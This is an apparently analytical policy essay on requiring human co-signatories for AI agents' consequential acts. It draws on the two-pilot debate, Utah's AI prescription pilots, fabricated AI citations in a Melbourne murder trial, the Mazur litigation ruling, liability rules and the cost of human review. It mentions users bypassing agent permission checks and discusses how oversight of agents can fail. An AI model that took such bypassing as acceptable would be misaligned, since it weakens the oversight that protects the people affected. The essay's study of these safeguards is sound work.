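A 2025 study for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) examined whether relaxing the two-pilot requirement would be as safe as keeping it. It concluded that researchers could not sufficiently demonstrate an equal level of safety with current cockpit designs. The study did not find the change dangerous, but the requirement stayed in place because those proposing the change had the burden of proof. The Monopolies and Mergers Commission instead put that burden on the defenders of the two-counsel rule. The case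 for putting it on the proposers is stronger in aviation, because passengers, like hospital patients, have no say in the decision and could die if it is wrong.

The hazards that stood in the way show how many jobs the second pilot does:

- **Incapacity.** A pilot who faints or has a heart attack needs someone to notice and take over. If the only other pilot is asleep, the aircraft itself would have to detect the problem.
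- **Drowsiness.** Cruise is monotonous, and a lone pilot has nobody to talk to and nobody to notice if they nod off.
- **Sleep inertia.** People are slow and confused for a while after waking. The resting pilot could return to the cockpit quickly in an emergency and still be in no condition to make decisions.
- **Physical needs.** A lone pilot has to go to the toilet, which would leave the controls unattended or require waking the other pilot.
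- **Cross-checking.** With two pilots awake, one can notice that the other has entered the wrong altitude or misheard an instruction.

Only the last of these is checking in the sense of the specimen rule. The others are about keeping a capable person available throughout the flight. The junior barrister did a similar job when a leader left for another trial and did not return. An organisation that counted only the errors a co-signatory caught might therefore remove the one person who could take over when the agent stopped working.

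Some of these hazards have no direct equivalent for an AI agent, because it does not sleep or need the toilet. But an agent can lose its connection or start behaving strangely, and the person who takes over will need time to get oriented, like someone with sleep inertia. A finance manager who has approved nothing for six months will not know which payments are half finished or which suppliers changed their details last week. A company that drops the routine signature should still have someone practise running the work without the agent.

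The study also illustrates why a clean record could not supply the evidence. Suppose that two pilots together let a fatal failure happen once in ten million flights. By the rule of three, it would take thirty million flights with a single pilot in the cruise, and no such failure, to show that this arrangement was no worse. For failures this rare, the evidence has to come from examining each hazard and testing the defence against it, for example by measuring in a simulator how well pilots perform just after waking. Regulators will face the same problem with AI agents that control power stations or chemical plants.

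### When the requirement should return

A release from the pairing rule rests on evidence about a particular system doing particular work, so some of that evidence stops applying when either changes. The most obvious change is a new model version. In its safety protocol, Doctronic expects to update the system regularly and says it will use clinical outcomes in training. The protocol does not provide for physicians to resume approving renewals after an update. The state could order this, since it can add safeguards or end the pilot at any time, but it would first have to learn that the update mattered.

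TechTarget quotes a commentary on the pilot in which Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy at Stanford, warned that once an institution has accepted a tool, the vendor may change it substantially with less scrutiny than the tool faced at the start. One example is tuning the system to approve more, which Oskowitz mentioned. That change could look minor to the company but matter a great deal to a patient.

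Utah's newer pilots have firmer terms. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reported that the state added three in October 2026, including one that lets an AI system issue *first* prescriptions for acne. At first, two independent physicians must approve each prescription. The company may apply to move to later review only after the AI and the physicians have agreed at least 95 per cent of the time over hundreds of cases, and only if the system has never missed a mandatory stopping point. A severe adverse event pauses the automated route and brings back physician review of every case.

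Whether a system passes could depend on how agreement is defined. With a 95 per cent threshold, Doctronic would fail on its 91 per cent figure but pass on its 97 per cent figure. Whoever sets the threshold should therefore specify, before anyone has seen the results, whose opinion counts.

Bringing back full review after a severe event is sensible, only partly for statistical reasons. One serious error in 250 renewals raises the highest error rate compatible with the results only from 1.2 to about 1.9 per cent. But the error may reveal a fault that affects many other patients, such as a failure to recognise a drug under its brand name. Physicians should keep approving renewals until the company has found the cause and looked for other cases.

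Restarting from zero after every update would be excessive. Software companies release small fixes constantly, and a rule that made each one burdensome would encourage them to leave known faults unfixed. An easier first step is to run the new version on stored cases and have physicians examine every decision that changes. This works well for a system that reads a fixed file, like a mammogram, but less well for Doctronic's, which interviews the patient. A new version might ask different questions, and nobody knows how the old patients would have answered them. Such a system therefore needs some new cases with prior approval.

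The specimen rule has no procedure for any of this. It could add two clauses:

- **(h)** The regulator may let an agent do one kind of listed act alone if evidence shows that the error rate would be no higher than with a co-signatory, or low enough for the harm at stake. The permission covers only the version, tools, information and limits that the evidence concerned. It expires after a year.
- **(i)** The co-signatory requirement returns at once after a serious error, or if any of the things listed in clause (h) changes in a way that could affect decisions. Someone independent of the supplier decides whether a change could do so.

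Clause (h) allows two standards because the better one is not always available. A screening programme can compare error rates with and without a second reader, but a new kind of agent may have no such history. The expiry date is meant for changes that nobody announces, which can happen even when the agent's software stays the same. Its patients may get older, a drug may acquire a new safety warning, or criminals may learn how to deceive it.

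Clause (i) will work only if somebody is available to sign. A clinic that has moved its physicians to other work cannot restore full review the same afternoon, and will be tempted to let the agent carry on. It should have to stop the automated renewals until it has enough physicians, and arrange emergency supplies for patients who would otherwise run out.

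## Who answers for a signed act

A co-signatory who catches few errors may still be useful after something goes wrong. A signature names a person whom an investigator can question, a regulator can discipline and an injured party can sue. None of this works on an AI agent, which has no licence or money to lose.

The person best able to explain a signed act may not be the best one to sue. A finance manager who approved the forged £180,000 invoice could explain what happened, but probably could not repay the money. Compensation usually has to come from an employer or an insurer.

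People may also check more carefully when they know they will have to answer for a mistake. A pairing rule depends on this effect, but a murder case in Melbourne suggests the effect can be weak.

### Unsigned submissions in a murder case

In 2025 the Supreme Court of Victoria was trying a 16-year-old boy accused of murdering a woman in April 2023. According to Woods, in *Judge sprays lawyers for filing error-riddled AI papers*, the prosecution, the defence and two psychiatrists agreed that he had been mentally impaired at the time. Rishi Nathwani KC led the defence, with a junior. On 30 July Justice James Elliott asked both sides for written submissions on whether he had the power to send the boy to a youth justice centre. They could make joint submissions if they agreed.

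In *Bipartisan Submissions in a Criminal Trial Infected with Hallucinating AI*, Meredith (2025) reprints the judge's account of a trial in which the defence used AI to help draft joint submissions and sent them to the prosecution's barristers and solicitors. At 4.38 pm on 5 August the prosecution replied that it agreed with them. Sixteen minutes later the defence solicitors emailed the submissions to the judge's staff, and they filed them soon afterwards, though no lawyer on either side had signed them.

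The judge's staff could not find some of the cases the document cited. On the morning before the hearing, they asked the lawyers for copies. Nathwani replied that the cases did not exist, apologised and took full responsibility. The document also contained invented quotations from a speech in Parliament. The defence later said that it had checked the first citations, found them accurate and assumed the rest were too. The prosecution had not checked any because it agreed with the conclusion.

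A corrected version arrived that afternoon, but it cited legislation that did not exist, including a provision that Parliament had supposedly added to an Act and later repealed. Neither side's barristers had reviewed the document properly. CBS News' *Lawyer apologizes for fake quotes, fabricated judgments generated by AI* reports that the errors delayed the case by 24 hours. On 14 August Elliott found the boy not guilty of murder because of mental impairment.

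The boy had both a leader and a junior, so the defence would have satisfied the two-counsel rule. Either barrister, the solicitors or the prosecution could have looked up the cases. Opposing lawyers normally have the strongest motive to find a mistake, but these lost it once they liked the answer. A co-signatory who wants the agent's action to go ahead lacks the same motive. For example, a sales manager whose bonus depends on a contract is a poor choice to approve the discount that would win it.

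The defence's method of checking was also weak. Suppose a document cites twelve cases and the last four are invented. A lawyer who checks the first three will find nothing wrong. One who picks three at random has about a 75 per cent chance of including at least one invented case:

1 − (8/12 × 7/11 × 6/10) ≈ 0.75

With only twelve citations, there is little excuse for not checking them all.

The second document is more worrying. Nathwani had taken full responsibility only hours earlier, so the defence had every reason to check the replacement, but it did not, perhaps because of the rush before the hearing. His acceptance of responsibility helped the court, which had an explanation by the end of the day, but it did not make the replacement accurate.

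A bare signature might have changed little, but a more specific one could have helped. According to Conveyancing News' *AI in Legal Practice* (2026), Britain's Upper Tribunal now requires legal representatives to sign a statement confirming that every authority they cite exists, that the citation leads to it and that it supports the point. A lawyer who has not opened the cases cannot honestly sign that. Clause (f) of the specimen rule also requires signatories to state what they have confirmed.

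### The debt claim in *Mazur*

In Melbourne, nobody disputed that the barristers answered for the document. The English case *Mazur* tested whether a lawyer can answer for work someone else has done, perhaps without the lawyer seeing it first.

The case began when a law firm said that two former clients, Julia Mazur and Jerome Stuart, had left a bill of more than £50,000 unpaid. It hired a second firm, Goldsmith Bowers, to recover the money. Peter Middleton, head of commercial litigation at Goldsmith Bowers, signed the details of the claim and submitted it through the court's website. Mazur and Stuart, who represented themselves, discovered that he had no practising certificate.

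The Legal Services Act 2007 makes it a crime to "carry on" the conduct of litigation without authorisation, with a maximum sentence of two years in prison. The conduct of litigation includes starting a claim and taking formal steps such as serving documents. In September 2025 Mr Justice Sheldon ruled in the High Court that unauthorised staff could support a solicitor in this work but could not do it themselves, even under supervision. Many firms had clerks who issued routine claims, and the ruling meant that those clerks might be committing a crime.

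The Court of Appeal sets out the arguments in *Julia Mazur & Ors v Chartered Institute of Legal Executives* (2026). The Law Society, which represents solicitors, at first defended a rule very like pairing. Under that rule, a clerk could prepare a claim, but a solicitor had to approve it before it went to the court, even if the legal deadline was about to pass and nobody could reach the solicitor.

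The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) then suggested an exception that would let a firm with rigorous controls issue some simple debt claims that no solicitor had seen in advance. The Law Society adopted the exception, which undermined its own argument, because if a clerk could lawfully issue a claim that no solicitor had approved, something other than prior approval had to make it lawful. The Chartered Institute of Legal Executives (CILEX), which brought the appeal, said that the solicitor's continuing responsibility made it lawful.

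On 31 March 2026 the Court of Appeal agreed with CILEX. In the main judgment, Sir Colin Birss held that "conduct of litigation" refers to the tasks, while to "carry on" means to direct, control and take responsibility for them. A clerk may therefore do any of the tasks on a solicitor's behalf, while the solicitor carries on the litigation. Some work will need approval in advance, but for routine work, regular meetings and checks on a sample of files may be enough. The phases of Utah's prescription pilot cover much the same range of supervision. Nobody appealed further, so the decision stands, as Coupland (2026) confirmed in *Mazur*.

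The solicitor's responsibility has to be real. Birss discussed a 1940 case in which a solicitor was away from his office for weeks at a time and left the litigation to an experienced clerk. The House of Lords made the solicitor pay the other side's costs personally, although he said the misconduct was not his own. CILEX also accepted that, while a solicitor on a week's holiday could still be responsible for what the staff did, one on a year's sabbatical could not. Lady Justice Andrews, who agreed with Birss, said the question was whether the unauthorised person was "in truth acting on behalf of" the authorised one.

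Middleton signed the claim, but Birss had no doubt that the supervising solicitor, a Mr Ashall, was responsible. Ashall had given evidence that he and Middleton spoke regularly about individual cases and met monthly to discuss Middleton's work.

The person who signs an act and the person who answers for it can be different people, so a pairing rule should specify who answers rather than leave people to infer it from the name on the form.

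### Whether the reasoning covers an AI agent

*Mazur* was about human staff, but parts of its reasoning would apply to an AI agent. If a solicitor carries on litigation by controlling it and taking responsibility for it, it should not matter much whether a clerk or a program fills in the claim form. The offence applies to a "person", and an AI system is not legally a person. A solicitor who uses an agent might not need the law on delegation, since a court could treat the agent as a tool and the work as the solicitor's own.

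Other parts fit AI agents less well. Birss relied on a practice of delegating to clerks that went back to Victorian times, and inferred that Parliament knew of it in 2007 and did not mean to abolish it. Parliament cannot have had AI agents in mind. Delegation to an agent also lacks one safeguard, the risk of prosecution that a clerk faces for exceeding the solicitor's instructions.

An English court would probably still extend the reasoning to an agent that a solicitor really controls, but it is harder to say what counts as control. The distinction between a holiday and a sabbatical depends on how long the solicitor is away, which suits a clerk who issues a few claims a day. An agent might issue a year's worth of claims in an afternoon, so the number and seriousness of its acts since the solicitor last checked would be a better measure of control than the number of days.

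The reasoning is less helpful to a company that sells a litigation agent directly to the public. People may conduct their own cases, but the Court of Appeal confirmed that they cannot delegate that right to an unauthorised third party. In an earlier case, an unauthorised company served a claim form for a client who had no solicitor. The judges distinguished the company from a postal worker who merely delivers an envelope, because it had taken responsibility for serving the document. A company whose agent ran a customer's case might be in the same position, although it would presumably argue that it had only sold software.

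### What the regulator expects

The SRA published new guidance on supervision on 12 June 2026. It runs to 24 pages, up from nine, according to Legal Futures' *SRA rewrites supervision guidance after Mazur ruling*. *Effective supervision* lets solicitors direct work either by giving instructions on each case or by designing a standard process that sends unusual problems up to them. Solicitors who check only a sample should include work that the other person did not ask them to look at. This sampling advice is good for agents too, because an agent that fails to recognise a difficult case will not refer it.

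One of the guidance's fictional examples resembles a human co-signing for a more capable agent. A solicitor three years after qualifying supervises an unauthorised colleague with 20 years' experience. The SRA says the solicitor remains responsible and can manage the situation with clear roles and good controls. But it also tells supervisors to consider whether they know enough to understand the work. A junior solicitor can ask an experienced colleague to explain a decision and will usually be able to follow the answer, but a co-signatory may not be able to do the same with an agent.

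In another example, a solicitor at a personal injury firm lets unauthorised staff write to medical experts and summarise their reports, but personally decides whether each report is adequate and whether it helps the claim. A firm could divide work with an AI agent in the same way, with the solicitor keeping the decisions that need legal judgement and delegating the work around them.

Under the SRA's guidance, a solicitor with a full caseload who looks at the work of ten paralegals every few months is not supervising them effectively. Nor is a firm that checks only a small sample of high-risk work because it has too much to read. The SRA expects a firm whose business depends on such work to pay for enough supervision.

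The section on AI is much less detailed. It calls for "appropriate human review" and requires an authorised individual to keep ultimate responsibility, but it does not specify how much review is appropriate or whether an agent may act before that review takes place.

The SRA's *Misuse of AI* (2026), a warning notice from August, states that solicitors remain accountable for their work however they prepared it, and that relying on an AI system's output is no defence to putting false citations before a court. Supervisors may also be in breach if a colleague's false citations reach a court without adequate review. The SRA received 42 reports of AI-related wrongdoing between July 2025 and July 2026, according to the Law Gazette. That figure cannot show how common the problem is, since it leaves out errors that nobody noticed or reported.

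### The moral crumple zone

Holding the co-signatory responsible may punish the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a human who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the system and the company behind it at the expense of the nearest operator. Htin's "liability sponge" is the same idea.

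The objection applies only when the person who signs for a machine's mistake had no realistic chance of preventing the harm. Nathwani could have discovered the invented cases by searching for them, so it was fair to hold him responsible. But it would be unfair to blame a doctor for approving an AI system's reading of a tumour that no human eye could see.

A power to refuse is part of that chance. Under the specimen rule, nobody has to sign, but an employee who refuses may annoy a manager, who can then ask someone more obliging. Silks in Scotland, Queensland and Hong Kong could use their right to refuse a case without a junior because they were self-employed and had other clients. An employed co-signatory needs more protection. The employer should not be able to punish a refusal made in good faith, and anyone asked to sign afterwards should see that a colleague has refused.

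Signatories also need time to check what they sign. If confirming a new bank account by telephone takes ten minutes, one person can confirm at most 42 in a seven-hour day. An employer who sends that person 200 requests a day has in effect decided that most of them will go unchecked, and should answer for that decision. In two of the SRA's fictional examples of poor supervision, the firm that designed the arrangement is fined, £15,000 in one and £30,000 in the other, although the supervisors had also done badly.

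The third protection is to share liability with the company that uses the agent and the one that developed it, because they choose the agent's permissions, test it and decide how much its signatories can see. But each party can then blame the others while the victim waits. It would be better to let the victim recover the full amount from the company that used the agent, and let that company claim a share from the developer.

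### California's bar on blaming the machine

Under section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend a claim by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The law came into force on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. The campaign group EPIC gives a misdiagnosis and defamatory content as examples of harms the law could cover.

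The law makes a company liable for damage done by its AI system only if the injured person proves the claim. The company can still argue that it did not cause the harm or could not have foreseen it.

An AI agent's developer can present evidence that somebody else was at fault, such as a human co-signatory. If an agent prescribes an overdose, the developer cannot blame the agent, but it can blame the doctor who approved the prescription. The law therefore does not prevent the co-signatory from becoming a moral crumple zone. It may even give companies more reason to blame the human, because they cannot blame the machine.

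Shifting blame to a human co-signatory could make agents less safe. Suppose a fault will cause $1 million of harm and would cost the developer $600,000 to fix. A developer who expects to pay for all the harm will fix it. If a court would put 60 per cent of the blame on a doctor who co-signed, the developer expects to pay only $400,000, so leaving the fault alone is cheaper. Adding a signatory who rarely catches the fault would then remove the developer's reason to fix it.

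### Liability under the specimen rule

The specimen rule says what a signature means but not what follows if an approved act does harm. Two more clauses would deal with this:

- **(j)** The organisation that uses an agent must compensate anyone whom a listed act wrongfully harms, whether or not a co-signatory approved it. It may recover a fair share from the developer. Neither may reduce its share by blaming a co-signatory who had no realistic chance of preventing the harm.
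- **(k)** Co-signatories answer to their employer and any professional regulator for the truth of their statements under clause (f). The organisation must give them enough time to make those statements honestly, and must not penalise a refusal made in good faith. Anyone asked to approve the same act later must see the refusal.

If the finance manager had signed for the forged invoice without calling the supplier, the company would bear the loss and could discipline the manager for falsely stating that they had confirmed the account. If the manager had called and the agent had then paid a different account, the signature would have been truthful, and the company's claim would be against the developer.

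The case is harder when a manager telephones the number on the forged invoice and speaks to the forger. The manager has used a source other than the agent, but not an independent one. Whether the mistake was honest or careless depends on what the company had taught its signatories and whether the original contract was easy to find. A regulator or a court would have to look at the facts, and could at least ask the manager what happened.

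## What the second signatory costs and whose work it protects

Clause (k) of the specimen rule requires an organisation to give its co-signatories enough time to check what they sign, and the organisation has to pay for that time. At the Bar the client paid for the second barrister, and for many years the fee did not depend on how much work that barrister did. The money also kept juniors in work while they gained experience. A pairing rule for AI agents might do the same for graduates, whose first jobs have become harder to find.

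### The two-thirds fee

In the early twentieth century, a junior who appeared with a leader in England normally charged two thirds of the leader's fee. In 1913 the Solicitors' Journal gave the proportion as either two thirds or three quarters, rounded to whole guineas (a guinea was £1.05). The same proportion applied to "refreshers", the further fees barristers charge when a trial continues. The junior's reputation and share of the work did not affect the proportion.

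Suppose a leader charged £3,000. The junior charged £2,000, so the client paid £5,000, or 67 per cent more than the leader's fee. A third barrister charged two thirds of the junior's fee, which added £1,333. Because each fee was two thirds of the one before, even an endless line of juniors could not have cost the client more than three times the leader's fee:

£3,000 × (1 + 2/3 + 4/9 + …) = £9,000

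The Solicitors' Journal objected that a junior working with a fashionable leader received far more than the junior could earn alone. It proposed paying the junior two thirds of the recognised minimum fee for the type of case, rather than two thirds of the leader's actual fee, which could include a premium for reputation. The minimum for an ordinary jury case in London was ten guineas, so a junior whose leader charged 100 guineas would have received about 7 guineas instead of 67.

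The Bar gave up the two-thirds rule about ten years before the two-counsel rule, though the exact date is unclear. In February 1967 an MP complained of a "new custom" by which a junior charged what he would have earned by doing the case alone (Hansard, 1967). In April 1968 the Attorney-General told Parliament that the Bar had voluntarily abandoned the rule and that juniors' fees had fallen as a result (Hansard, 1968), but a week later he said he had no figures for the size of the fall. The practice may have outlasted the rule, because the barrister Michael Beloff, who qualified in November 1967, recalls in *A View from the Bar* (2011) that juniors of that time received two thirds of the leader's fee.

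For roughly a decade, a client who wanted a silk had to hire a junior but no longer had to pay the junior a fixed proportion of the silk's fee. A rule for AI agents could likewise require a human co-signatory without setting the fee. The MP complained in 1967 that legal aid was supposed to pay for work actually done, and the same objection would apply to a standard charge for each signature. A careless signatory would receive as much per signature as a careful one, and so would earn much more per hour.

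### The price of a human check

Suppose an AI agent carries out an action for $0.50 and a person paid $60 an hour spends ten minutes reviewing it. The review costs $10, so the total is $10.50, or 21 times the cost of the agent alone. If a second AI system does the review for another $0.50, the total is $1, only twice the cost of the agent alone.

The junior cost less than the silk, whereas this human co-signatory costs twenty times as much as the agent. The charge depends on the reviewer's time, regardless of what the action is worth, so it is largest relative to the value of small tasks. The table uses invented values and assumes that people delegate a task only if it is worth more to them than it costs.

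| Task | Worth to the user | Agent alone ($0.50) | Machine pair ($1) | Agent and human ($10.50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File a receipt | $0.80 | Yes | No | No |
| Claim a refund for a late parcel | $6 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Correct a billing error | $40 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If users' time is also worth $60 an hour, using an agent with a human signatory saves money only on tasks that would take users more than ten and a half minutes to do themselves. For shorter tasks, a pairing rule works much like a ban on using the agent. That could make those tasks less safe, since people make mistakes too, as when a tired clerk copies bank details.

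The specimen rule avoids most of this because it lists only serious acts, and $10 is a trivial addition to a payment of £50,000. Let *p* be the proportion of proposed acts that are harmful, *s* the proportion of those that the checker stops, *L* the average loss from a harmful act and *C* the cost of a check. Checking pays for itself when:

p × s × L > C

If each harmful act would cost $5,000, a $10 check that stops 95 per cent of them pays for itself when more than one act in 475 is harmful. If each would cost $50,000, the threshold falls to one in 4,750. A $0.50 automated check that stops 89 per cent, the rate in Anthropic's experiment, has a threshold of one in 8,900 at the $5,000 loss.

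Some human checks are much quicker than ten minutes. Volunteers using the best approval screen that Hossain and colleagues tested took a median of 33 seconds and stopped about 76 per cent of unsafe requests. At $60 an hour, each check costs 55 cents. But the volunteers met far more unsafe requests than most signatories would, and 33 seconds is too short to telephone a supplier. The 55 cents also leaves out losses from interrupting the signatory or leaving an agent waiting all night for an answer.

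### Bundles and unrestricted systems

An organisation that pays $10 for every review will look for ways to spread the cost. If it has the signatory review twenty acts in ten minutes and sign once for all of them, the human review costs $0.50 per act, the same as the machine's, but the signatory has only thirty seconds for each act.

This may be adequate for a list of twenty regular payments that gives every payee, account and amount, but it would be inadequate for twenty unrelated changes to a company's records. Clause (b) of the specimen, which treats acts with the same purpose as one act, might encourage bundling, since a company could claim that a month of miscellaneous payments all had the purpose of "running the office". Clause (f) is the better protection because it still requires the signatory to have seen each act and confirmed its essential facts.

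Users could also switch to a system that never asks for approval. A bank can refuse an unsigned payment from any agent, but no such institution controls an agent's access to files on the user's own computer. Many Claude Code users already bypass permission checks that would take only a moment. A pairing rule is therefore most likely to work for acts that an institution, such as a bank, a pharmacy or a court office, can reject.

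The price of hiring a silk and a junior together kept silks out of small cases. This was useful because there were few silks, and one occupied with a minor debt was less available for a murder trial. Scarcity is a weak argument for making capable AI agents expensive, because a supplier can run many copies of the same system at once. Computing capacity is limited, but suppliers can already charge more when it is scarce. Pricing the best agents out of small tasks would mostly send those tasks to worse agents.

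### Fewer first jobs

The user has to pay the co-signatory, but that wage is also somebody's income, so a pairing rule might be attractive while employers are hiring fewer young people for office work.

The most detailed American evidence comes from the payroll company ADP. In *No Widespread Displacement* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen compared occupations by their exposure to AI, meaning how much of the work AI can do. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10 per cent in the less exposed ones. Young people's employment in the more exposed occupations was therefore about 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). A year earlier the gap was 15 per cent. Experienced workers had no comparable gap. The shortfall came mainly from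 reduced hiring, with little sign of extra departures.

In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and RAISE US, which a former US Commerce Secretary co-founded, published *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*. According to the summary in *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026), the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its trend from 2005 to 2019 would predict. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The report attributed the gap to a lack of hiring rather than layoffs.

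The 1.5 million figure depends on a trend that might have ended anyway. A smaller finding in the same report is more informative because it includes a comparison. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job advertisements in the year to June 2026 was 3 to 8 per cent below its average since 2021, while across the broader economy it hardly changed.

New graduates' earnings are further evidence of this. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a working paper from the US Census Bureau, found that initial employment fell by five percentage points among graduates in the subjects most exposed to AI. Their initial earnings fell by 13 per cent, partly because more of them went into lower-paying sectors.

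The evidence from law is harder to interpret. Hall (2026), in *The Law Graduate Reality Check Shows Record Numbers, Fewer Jobs*, reports that 92.8 per cent of America's law graduates of 2025 had jobs ten months later, the second-highest proportion on record. But the class had shrunk by about 2,700, or 7 per cent, to 36,206, and its members held roughly 2,700 fewer jobs than the previous class. Hall quotes a former head of the association that collects the figures, who thought a bigger class would have done considerably worse. That is plausible, but the fall in jobs alone can't confirm it, because a smaller class fills fewer jobs even when employers want just as many lawyers.

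Law firms elsewhere have been more explicit. MinterEllison became the first major Australian firm to say that AI was reducing its graduate hiring, according to LawFuel's *MinterEllison Slashing Graduate Jobs* (2026). In Israel, Shafir (2026) reported in Globes on 3 December that half of the large firms expected to cut trainee recruitment in the March round because of AI tools, by dozens of posts in total. The Global Recruiter's *AI Reduces Entry-Level Legal Hiring* (2026) reports that paralegal vacancies had fallen by more than 60 per cent since 2023 while the number of qualified solicitors kept growing. Vacancies can also fall because people stay longer in their jobs, and a firm may find it easier to blame AI for a smaller intake than to admit it has less work. Even so, these firms are describing their own plans, so their statements are hard to dismiss.

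### How much of the decline is due to AI

Patrick Harker, who ran the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia for ten years, suspects that interest rates explain much of it. In *Entry-level jobs were actually secret apprenticeships all along* (2026), he points out that advertisements for the occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March 2022, when the Federal Reserve began raising rates and eight months before ChatGPT appeared. He also cites an analysis of 238 million job advertisements that linked the decline to higher rates. Other figures he cites show that unemployment rose at a similar pace among young people without degrees, whose jobs have little exposure to AI.

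Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap in their data remains when they exclude technology firms and allow for interest rates and remote work. It also kept widening well after rates had peaked. The strongest evidence is that the losses are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, while employment is flat or rising where AI mainly assists workers. Higher interest rates do not obviously explain that difference.

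They also list weaknesses in their evidence. The gap shrinks when they account for education, and some of it appeared before people widely used generative AI. The gap is also larger in ADP's records than in national surveys, and some of their estimates change noticeably with the statistical method. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, notes that other researchers have found similar effects on young workers in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022. That timing fits the rise in interest rates at least as well as it fits the release of ChatGPT at the end of that November.

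AI probably caused part of the decline, but nobody yet knows how much. Harker himself accepts that the fall in hiring is concentrated where AI automates work. A government pairing rule meant to restore entry-level jobs would therefore address a problem of unknown size, and it would do nothing about any part of the decline caused by interest rates.

It might also create jobs for the wrong people. Any junior barrister could appear with a silk, but few new graduates would be competent to co-sign a prescription or a court filing under the specimen rule. The signing jobs would go mainly to experienced workers, who have suffered no comparable fall in employment. A government could lower the standard to let graduates in, but the signatures would then give less protection to the people relying on them.

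### Drafting and approving

Supporters of the two-counsel rule said that it trained juniors, whose work included drafting pleadings and examining witnesses. Harker describes a similar arrangement in other professions, where a law partner had to check and often redo a new associate's document, and a senior doctor often had to retake a patient history taken by a junior. In Harker's view, the work itself was worth little, and employers paid for it because it turned beginners into partners and consultants. The training was real, but he probably exaggerates how little the work was worth, since many firms charged clients high fees for it.

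A co-signatory reverses the junior's usual role by correcting the machine's draft instead of writing one. A trainee who drafts a claim has to decide which facts matter and which law applies, then learns from the senior's corrections where the reasoning went wrong. A trainee who approves a finished claim can skip all of that. Approving a sound claim shows the trainee one more example of sound work, but if the trainee approves a flawed one, nobody may ever point out the mistake.

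*How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (Anthropic, January 2026), describes an experiment in which 52 software engineers worked on tasks with an unfamiliar programming library. Some of them, chosen at random, had an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, those with the assistant averaged 50 per cent and those without it 67 per cent. Engineers who asked the assistant to explain things did much better than those who only had it write the code. The experiment covered one short session and did not involve approving an agent's actions, but it suggests that a trainee can produce or accept correct work without learning how it works.

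*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that formal education often lacks the unusual cases that people meet only on the job. Trainees could see some of these cases by co-signing, particularly if software sends only the unusual ones to a person. A trainee might then see more of them in a year than a junior once saw in five. But a trainee who hadn't handled ordinary cases might struggle to tell what was unusual about these.

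Some employers may build careers around correcting AI anyway. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (2026) sketches a path in which call-centre workers start by answering calls, then handle difficult cases, evaluate service quality, design the AI's conversations and finally supervise operations. Each step is meant to build judgement, with juniors practising on AI output. The paper leaves open whether firms will pay for such a path or hire fewer juniors.

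### Experienced people can lose skills

Signing could also weaken the skills of people who are already competent. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. Four centres in Poland had introduced AI that highlights suspicious areas on the screen. In *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported what happened when the same doctors worked without it.

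In the three months before the centres introduced AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months afterwards, the rate was 22.4 per cent in the 648 colonoscopies they did without AI. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The obvious explanation is that the doctors had come to rely on the highlighting and searched less carefully without it, but the study compared two periods, and other things may have changed between them. In the later period the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 per cent of examinations with AI, which is below their unaided rate before it arrived. Either their searching had deteriorated so much that the AI could not make up for it, or the later patients had fewer adenomas. The study is a good reason to measure people's unaided performance regularly, but it is too weak to establish how much skill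 they lost.

Machines can also take away the chance to learn a skill. Harker cites the researcher Matt Beane, who found before ChatGPT arrived that surgical robots were reducing the time trainee surgeons spent operating on patients. A hospital may not notice this for years, because its experienced surgeons still operate well.

A co-signatory who only reads and approves gets less practice than the Polish doctors, who were still moving the camera and examining the bowel themselves. Hiding the agent's answer until signatories have found their own would therefore let them practise as well as check. A doctor, for example, would choose a dose before seeing the agent's. The doctor could also handle a few cases a week without the agent, and the hospital could record how the results changed over time. This would cost more than a quick approval, but the hospital would at least find out whether its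 signatories could still recognise a wrong dose.

### Where future reviewers come from

If firms stop training juniors, they may eventually run short of people competent to sign. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) makes a similar argument about software, that replacing beginners with AI saves money now but reduces the later supply of experienced engineers.

*Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) explains the mechanism with an economic model. Novices have no savings and cannot borrow, so they do routine work for experts at low wages in exchange for training. When a machine does the routine work, novices have nothing to offer in return. The model simplifies a good deal, for instance by assuming that a novice always ends up exactly as skilled as the mentor. The assumption that novices cannot borrow is the important one, because a grant or a loan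 would let them pay for training with money instead.

The shortage would arrive slowly. A profession might have 9,000 competent reviewers, each of whom works for 30 years after ten years of training. About 300 retire every year and 300 newly trained people replace them. If firms cut their intake of trainees by a fifth, the number of reviewers stays the same for ten years. It then falls by 60 a year, reaching 8,400 after another ten years. If the firms then restore the old intake, the number still falls for ten more years, to 7,800, because the additional trainees are still in training.

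By then, AI agents might be so good that nobody needs 7,800 reviewers, let alone 9,000, and at the current rate of progress that seems quite likely for many tasks. But people who can judge the work themselves have to establish that the agents are good enough, as Utah's physicians are doing for prescription renewals. If a profession stopped training people because it expected better machines, fewer people would be able to make that judgment.

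### The charge of make-work

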